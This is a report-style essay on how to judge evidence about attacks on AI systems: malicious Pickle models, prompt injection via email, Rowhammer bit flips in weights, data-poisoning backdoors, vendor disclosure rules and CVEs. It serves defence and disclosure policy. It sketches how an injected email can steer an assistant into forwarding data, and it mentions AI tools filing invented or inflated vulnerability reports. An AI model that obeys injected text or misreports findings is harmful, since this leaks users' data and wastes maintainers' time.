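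Krawczyk and colleagues describe malicious models that two security companies, ReversingLabs and NSFOCUS, found on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Some were Pickle files, which can run hidden code when loaded, so an attacker can take over a developer's computer without changing any of the model's answers. The counterfeit PyTorch package of late 2022 also used a conventional method to steal files from AI developers. These cases fit the National Academies committee's judgement that the most likely risks come through ordinary cyber access. However, Krawczyk and colleagues call the coverage of malicious models very limited, and security companies are better at recognising hidden code than a subtly altered weight.

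### How prompt injection and bit flips would show up

Prompt injection needs no special access, and large collections of injected prompts exist, but most of them provide little evidence about attackers. Krawczyk and colleagues list 14 datasets. Despite its name, "Prompt Injection in the Wild" is a compilation of other datasets from two data-sharing sites. Another contains 602,000 samples, but they have no labels and cover a narrow range of attacks. In a third, 40 per cent of the 5,000 samples are jailbreaks, but that proportion depends on how its makers assembled the dataset. None of these figures measures how often strangers send malicious instructions to working assistants.

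Studies of actual incidents are more informative. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human supervision. The investigators mapped each incident to the techniques in ATLAS and looked for *chokepoints*, techniques that attackers rely on. A company with an AI assistant can use such an analysis without knowing how common the attacks are, because it can check whether its own assistant would permit the same steps.

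MITRE's project with industry has also produced scripts that simulate prompt injection against companies' chatbots. Defenders can use them to rehearse an attack and check whether their monitoring detects it. A successful simulated attack would belong under "demonstrated" in ATLAS, since no real attacker would have taken part.

Records of exploited software can also miss prompt injection because of how attacks are detected. Most of the sensors behind EPSS look for *signatures*, patterns that identify a known attack. Jacobs and colleagues explain in their 2019 study that, for some common website weaknesses, security companies rarely write a signature for each vulnerability because one set of signatures detects the whole class. Attacks on a particular flaw then don't appear in the data under that flaw's name. The same could happen with prompt injection. A filter that catches a suspicious email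 can report an attempted injection, but it may not be able to tell which product's weakness the sender was trying to exploit.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and a flaw in AI software that appears there deserves prompt attention. Absence from the catalogue is much less informative. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that in December 2022 it contained only 5.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities that sensors recorded attempts to exploit that month. The catalogue also lists numbered flaws in particular products, and an attacker who steers an assistant with a well-worded email may not need one.

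Bit flips would be even harder to observe, because the EPSS sensors mostly monitor network traffic and a Rowhammer attack runs as a program on the victim's machine. In the 2019 data, flaws described as local had about half the odds of exploitation of otherwise similar flaws. Some of that difference may exist because attackers exploit local flaws less often, but network sensors would also miss many local attacks, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

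The victim might not notice the attack either. If someone flips a bit in the weights of the company's assistant while the card's error correction is off, the hardware reports no error, and the engineers see only that the assistant has started to write nonsense. They would probably suspect a faulty update and reload the model, which would fix the problem but also overwrite the altered weight, the best evidence of the attack. With error correction on, the card might report an error, but bits also flip by accident, so the engineers would still have to work out whether anyone had caused it. Peter Gutmann's claim that no real attacker has ever used Rowhammer is therefore difficult to check, at least for attacks of this kind.

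### Training data as the greatest risk

The RAND analysts ranked training data as the greatest overall risk in generative AI. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had published a similar view six years earlier. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) called poisoning the main security problem for developers who reuse an existing dataset, because even a trusted supplier cannot guarantee that nobody has tampered with it. They thought the chance of targeted tampering might be very small when developers gather public data themselves. The later finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor makes that exception look less safe.

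Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis that seems to contradict RAND. It classified 500 attacks from a dataset that carries the ATLAS name, placing 53.6 per cent at the model level, 35.2 per cent at the data level and 11.2 per cent in deployment. But 500 is about 15 times the number of case studies in version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, so most of these attacks cannot be ATLAS case studies. Without knowing how many were incidents and how many were experiments, a reader can't tell whether the percentages reflect what happens to deployed systems or what researchers like to study.

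Even a reliable count of incidents would not show whether RAND's ranking is right. The ranking is based on how far a weakness in the training data can spread and how long it lasts, so one poisoned dataset could matter more than a thousand malicious emails. Poisoning is also unusually easy to miss because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. An attacker may poison a dataset a year before using the trigger, and by then the developer may have no copy of the original data to examine. RAND's ranking is a reasonable inference from the structure of these systems, but the incident catalogues contain little evidence for or against it.

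### Silence and single incidents

An attack reaches a public catalogue only if the victim notices it, identifies the method and tells someone. Suppose that victims notice one attack in five, trace half of those to the right vulnerability class and publish a tenth of the cases they have traced. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

> 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

If attackers exploited a vulnerability class 100 times in a year and each attack had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that the catalogues would contain none of them would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. An analyst who initially considered 100 attacks and no attacks equally likely should still give the 100 attacks a 27 per cent chance after a year without reports. If one attack in ten became public, the chance of no reports would fall to about 0.003 per cent, and the same analyst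 could almost rule out the 100 attacks. A lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that victims readily recognise, such as those that make a chatbot insult customers, than against backdoors or bit flips.

Attackers may also be ignoring a vulnerability class for reasons that will change. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a real attacker to choose the easiest way to reach a goal. As long as criminals can get past a detector by changing the lettering of a logo, they have no reason to calculate gradients. The absence of gradient attacks is therefore little evidence of how well the detector would resist them. If the detector's owner fixed the logo weakness, the next easiest attack might become common.

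A single recorded incident proves that someone has used an attack outside the laboratory. To estimate a rate from it, an analyst would need to know how many systems were exposed, for how long, and what share of incidents become public. One leak among ten assistants would be more alarming than one among a million. Chance also makes the rate uncertain. If a complete catalogue showed one incident in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one incident in 40 years to more than five a year, assuming that incidents occur independently. Incidents also tend to become famous because they are unusual, so the famous ones are a poor sample of the rest.

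The company cannot make other organisations report their attacks, but it can make its own records more informative. It could put fake customer records in the live system and raise an alarm if one leaves. It could store the text that the assistant read before each outgoing message, so that an investigator could find an injected instruction. It could ask the cloud provider to report memory errors from the cards it rents, and keep a copy of the running weights before reloading a model that misbehaves. If these measures raised the chance of recognising an attack from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, a year with no recognised attacks would be good evidence that few people had attacked the assistant successfully, but it would not show how the assistant would fare against someone who had not yet tried.

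## What vendors and public bodies accept as evidence

Some of the assistant's weaknesses are in parts that the company cannot change. If its team finds that an injected email can steer the rented model, or that the cloud provider's cards allow bit flips, it has to persuade someone else to act, and whoever receives the report decides what counts as evidence.

### Which reports AI vendors accept

A disclosure policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw to a company and which flaws the company wants to hear about. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched bounty platforms, search engines and vendors' websites for the policies of 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists. For 96 vendors (36 per cent) they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. Another 40 per cent ran bounty programmes, 16 per cent accepted reports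 without paying for them, and the remaining 8 per cent gave only a contact address. Model providers were the easiest to reach, with only 8 per cent lacking a channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms.

Just 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers counted how often these policies accepted or excluded particular problems.

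| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small. The paper gives an acceptance rate of 71 per cent for prompt injection, but that is 10 mentions out of 14, and about 250 vendors did not mention it at all. Vendors that do not mention an attack may still fix it. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had no AI rules in its policy but patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The survey ends in August 2025, when vendors were revising their policies quickly, and it could not cover the rules of private programmes.

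Vendors most readily accepted problems they defined by the security goal an attacker would defeat, such as keeping customers' data separate. The most common reason for excluding a problem was a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight vendors cited. Asana, for example, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven vendors called the behaviour expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session.

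A demonstration can sometimes bring an excluded problem back into scope. Of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues identified as actively encouraging AI reports, five make exceptions for demonstrable harm, and four for problems with reproducible results or a strong proof of concept. Piao and colleagues describe no similar exception for a strong argument.

### Reporting a whole class

Suppose the company's team concludes that outsiders can steer any assistant that reads email they send. The finding may be correct and important, but it lacks a product version, steps to reproduce and a demonstration of data theft. A vendor could reject it as expected behaviour, unproven, and impossible to reproduce or patch, but that would be almost no evidence that the team was wrong.

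Vendors have a reasonable motive for this. They pay bounties for problems their staff can check and fix, and anyone could send the same general warning to all 264 companies. OpenAI has argued that model security issues suit bounties poorly because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI and seven other vendors take reports of these issues through a separate channel, without a reward.

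The team could instead report its finding in a form that fits the rules. It could plant a fake customer record, send an email that makes the assistant forward the record, and describe the result as unauthorised data access, which none of the policies excluded. The report should state how many attempts the team made and how many succeeded. If the attack works one time in twenty, a vendor employee who tries it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it work, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce.

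Even after a successful report of this kind, the vendor may block that one email and consider the matter closed, although the underlying cause affects every other assistant built the same way. The vendor may also be the wrong recipient, because the company that sells an application often does not control the model inside it. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's provider or tell researchers whose model they use.

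Only 5 per cent of the surveyed vendors accept reports of discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, although these problems made up 41 per cent of the public incidents that the researchers linked to those vendors. News coverage probably inflates the 41 per cent figure, since journalists are more likely to report an offensive answer than leaked model weights. Still, a problem's absence from bounty rules is poor evidence that it does little damage.

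### Poor weapons, useful tests

CSET's *Securing AI* (Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman, March 2022) finds that exploits for machine learning are less useful in practice than exploits for ordinary software, yet it recommends that people who disclose flaws give more priority to providing proofs of concept.

The argument for the first position is that such exploits often fail outside the laboratory. Researchers tend to assume the attacker has the necessary access, and they may ignore changing light, noisy data and extra sensors. For instance, someone might paint a pattern on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system, but the disguise fails if the system recognises the launcher in even one frame.

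The second position is that defenders need a proof of concept to find out which systems have the flaw. With ordinary software, a security team can usually look up whether its version is vulnerable, because every customer receives the same code. Fine-tuned models differ between customers, so each customer has to test its own model by trying the attack. Lohn and Hoffman consider such a proof of concept safer to share than a conventional exploit because it would be less useful to criminals.

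The two positions are compatible, but the first weakens the second, because an unreliable exploit is also an unreliable test. Suppose an attack works on only 30 per cent of the systems that have a flaw and never works on systems without it. If a team initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its system has the flaw, and the attack fails, it should still put the chance at 41 per cent. The team needs several different attacks, or one that it has adapted to its own model.

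The argument that sharing is safe is also weaker now. Lohn and Hoffman wrote before the public release of ChatGPT, and their main examples are image classifiers. An attacker can paste a published prompt injection into an email, and in the later competitions some of these attacks worked on many models. Someone who reports a prompt injection today has more reason to give it to the vendor and affected customers before publishing it.

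Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures of machine-learning flaws to reach users as well as vendors, because users can restrict what a system does. This makes users a better audience for findings about a whole class of vulnerabilities. Governments and vendors have built disclosure around patches. US policy expected vendors to patch the flaws the government revealed to them, and the British government did not disclose flaws in software it considered "vulnerable-by-design", since fixing one would bring no benefit. But many machine-learning flaws have no good patch. In one competition to protect image classifiers, the winning defence cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Based on an argument about prompt injection, a company with an email assistant could require customers to confirm each outgoing message, without waiting for a vendor to accept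 an exploit.

### Can a model have a CVE?

When people in the industry accept that a product has a flaw, they often give it an identifier in the CVE catalogue. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that administrators may overlook a flaw without one, however well researchers understand it. One reason is that the US government's vulnerability database lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, and people usually read a federal instruction to patch "all known vulnerabilities" as meaning the ones in that database. Another is that commercial scanners depend on the identifiers.

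Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning algorithms and in individual trained models received these identifiers. The catalogue's rules at the time allowed for either. Anything a product's owner considered a vulnerability had to count as one, and the organisations that assign identifiers otherwise had wide discretion. The catalogue already contained an entry for a weakness in MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that many products used, so an identifier could cover something close to a whole class of vulnerabilities.

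However, the rules allowed a single identifier for a shared design only if nobody could use the design securely. Prompt injection might not meet that condition, because an assistant that can only produce text may be safe enough even if an outsider can steer it.

NVIDIA uses a similar point to argue that identifiers should generally go to the software around a model. In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the company compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed them on. NVIDIA proposes two questions for any suggested CVE:

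- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It answers no to both in almost every case. The one exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the altered weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove. Even then, it often prefers to check where the data and weights came from.

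NVIDIA has a commercial interest here because it releases its own models and sells the hardware on which most others run. Its proposal would keep most flaws off the models' records, but framework makers, including NVIDIA, would still be responsible for flaws in their frameworks.

The first question is harder to answer than NVIDIA suggests. Microsoft's severity guidelines give the example of a model that "incorrectly" ranks text from an untrusted source above its operator's rules. By that description the model has made a mistake, even if the application determines how much damage follows. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, success rates differed widely between models, contrary to the second question's assumption that models share these weaknesses about equally. A buyer could use that information, but a CVE entry would convey it badly. Such entries normally list a version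 as affected or unaffected, and every model in the competition would have been listed as affected.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, agree with NVIDIA that most attacks apply to nearly all models, but reach a different conclusion. NVIDIA would keep the existing system and apply it to applications. Bieringer and colleagues think adapting existing reporting to AI is bound to fail, and want a separate system under an independent body. It would record which weaknesses attackers exploit and in what circumstances. The circumstances matter because a vision system that confuses red with green is far more dangerous in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that identifies apples. They don't ask for CVEs for models, since virtually every model has potential vulnerabilities and they see little value in recording that again.

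They also suggest a way to report an incident without revealing a confidential model. The victim would identify the cause and reproduce the attack on a public model, so that other providers could test their own models. Such a report would combine an argument about the cause with a demonstration, and would suit a finding about a class of vulnerabilities much better than a bug bounty form does. This approach depends on identifying the cause correctly, which the researchers admit may be impossible. A successful reproduction could also mislead if the public model fails for a different reason.

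### Grading by outcome

An identifier does not indicate how urgently a vendor should act, and scorers often disagree about severity. Microsoft limits their discretion by publishing severity ratings for each kind of AI flaw. As of June 2026, it rates prompt injection Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click. Copying a model through its answers is Critical if the weights are confidential and Low if they are public. Microsoft does not count extracting a service's system prompt (its operator's standing instructions) as a vulnerability.

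Under this arrangement, an analysis of who owns the data and what the attacker can do with it determines the grade, and a demonstration can show that the attacker can actually do this. Even if the model and the injected text were the same, the flaw would be Critical on Microsoft's scale if the company's assistant forwarded a record as soon as it read a stranger's email, but Important if a customer had to approve the message first.

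Microsoft explicitly asked for proof when it introduced the scheme in August 2023, in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. A report of data poisoning had to show that the poisoning had affected the finished model. For a backdoor, this meant showing that it survived training and that a particular input could trigger it. Souly and colleagues had not tested their backdoors against safety training, so their evidence might not have met this standard if the target had been a Microsoft product. The 2026 classification has no poisoning category, although Microsoft reserves the right to grade unlisted problems.

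In 2023 Microsoft said that its ordinary rules on tampering already covered anyone who directly changed a model's stored weights. An analyst who finds a way to change the weights through hardware, such as by flipping bits, can therefore report it as ordinary tampering, a category that security staff have used for years.

Jailbreaks have no comparable scale yet. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed one modelled on CVSS on 30 June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Without outside scorers, vendors would still rate jailbreaks of their own models. An opinion article, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argues that developers already grade reports about their own models by rules outsiders cannot see.

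### When reports and exploits became cheap

Requiring a proof of concept used to deter weak reports, partly because building one took skill and time. Language models have reduced the need for both. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, have published unusually frank accounts of the result.

The curl project began paying for reports in 2019 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities that way. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* in January 2026 that the payments would stop. He wrote that more than 15 per cent of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but that the share had fallen below 5 per cent in 2025. Many of the others were "AI slop", machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and the volunteers sometimes needed a long time to disprove them.

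The project had already tried other filters, which targeted the people submitting reports and did not test their claims. LWN, a free software news site, reports that asking people on a form to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming reduced the problem without ending it.

The situation reversed within three months. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said that invented reports were no longer a problem and that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 to 16 per cent. Nearly all reports now involved AI, and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. If a period in 2025 brought 100 reports, of which at most 5 were real, the same period in 2026 would bring about 200, of which about 31 would be real and 169 would not. Maintainers had at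 least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix and also more reports to reject, though a larger share of the rejected reports described genuine but less serious bugs.

The cause of the improvement is hard to determine because, within a few months, curl stopped paying for reports and changed its reporting platform twice, while AI tools also improved. In a poll that Stenberg called unscientific, maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, which suggests that the tools mattered more than curl's own rules.

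Proofs of concept have also become easier and cheaper to produce. Stenberg notes that reporters now often include a good one, which used to be a complicated part of their work and now takes "a prompt or two". Others have measured the cost for flaws that are already public. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, valmarelox describes a system that produced working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about $1 each. These figures come from the system's builders, and the system attacks test applications that it has written to contain the flaw. University researchers got a more informative result by trying their system of language models on 841 CVEs from 2024 and 2025. It reproduced 428 of them (51 per cent) with working exploits, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE.

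Both systems started from published descriptions of conventional software flaws, so the figures do not show what it would cost a model to find a new flaw or carry out a Rowhammer attack. They do affect how a team should read older evidence, such as the data from 2016 to 2018, in which attackers were much likelier to exploit flaws that had a public proof of concept. If anyone can now produce such code for half of all published flaws, for a few dollars each, its existence will be a much weaker sign of which flaws attackers will choose.

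Requiring a demonstration now does less to limit the number of reports, because an honest reporter can produce one with little effort. It is still a good way to screen out invented flaws if the recipient runs the demonstration, since a script that fails to crash the program exposes a false claim faster than arguing about the code. Checking only that a report contains a demonstration achieves almost nothing, because a language model can write a convincing one that doesn't work.

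Running the code also does not settle the question of impact. In May 2026, curl's maintainers received an analysis of their code by Anthropic's Mythos model, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, as are human reporters. People have to make that judgement by reasoning about the program's guarantees to its users, and they now have to make it more often. Stenberg expects curl's release of 14 October 2026 to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one serious enough for the project to bring the date forward.

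Prompt injection reports require more checking. A reporter can easily invent a transcript of an assistant misbehaving, and a genuine transcript may show an attack that rarely works. A vendor could ask for a script that sends the attack message 100 times to a fresh test account and counts the successes, and then run the script itself.

### What the EU's code asks for

Regulators want to know about risks that nobody has yet reported. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the Act defines reportable incidents by the harm done and does not require details of the underlying security flaw.

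The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks for both tests and reasoned models of the risks they relate to, and neither is enough alone. Providers who sign the code agree to develop scenarios in which their model could cause large-scale harm, to model how that harm would come about, and to evaluate the model itself. They then estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, using numbers, categories or both.

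Under the code, providers should also test hard enough to bring out what the model can do, so that a weak test is not mistaken for evidence of safety. They should state which attackers their security against weight theft is meant to stop, much as RAND did with its five categories. These duties fall on the model provider, so the company with the email assistant would probably not have to produce such evidence itself. It could ask the provider which injection tests it had run and what it had assumed about the application around the model.
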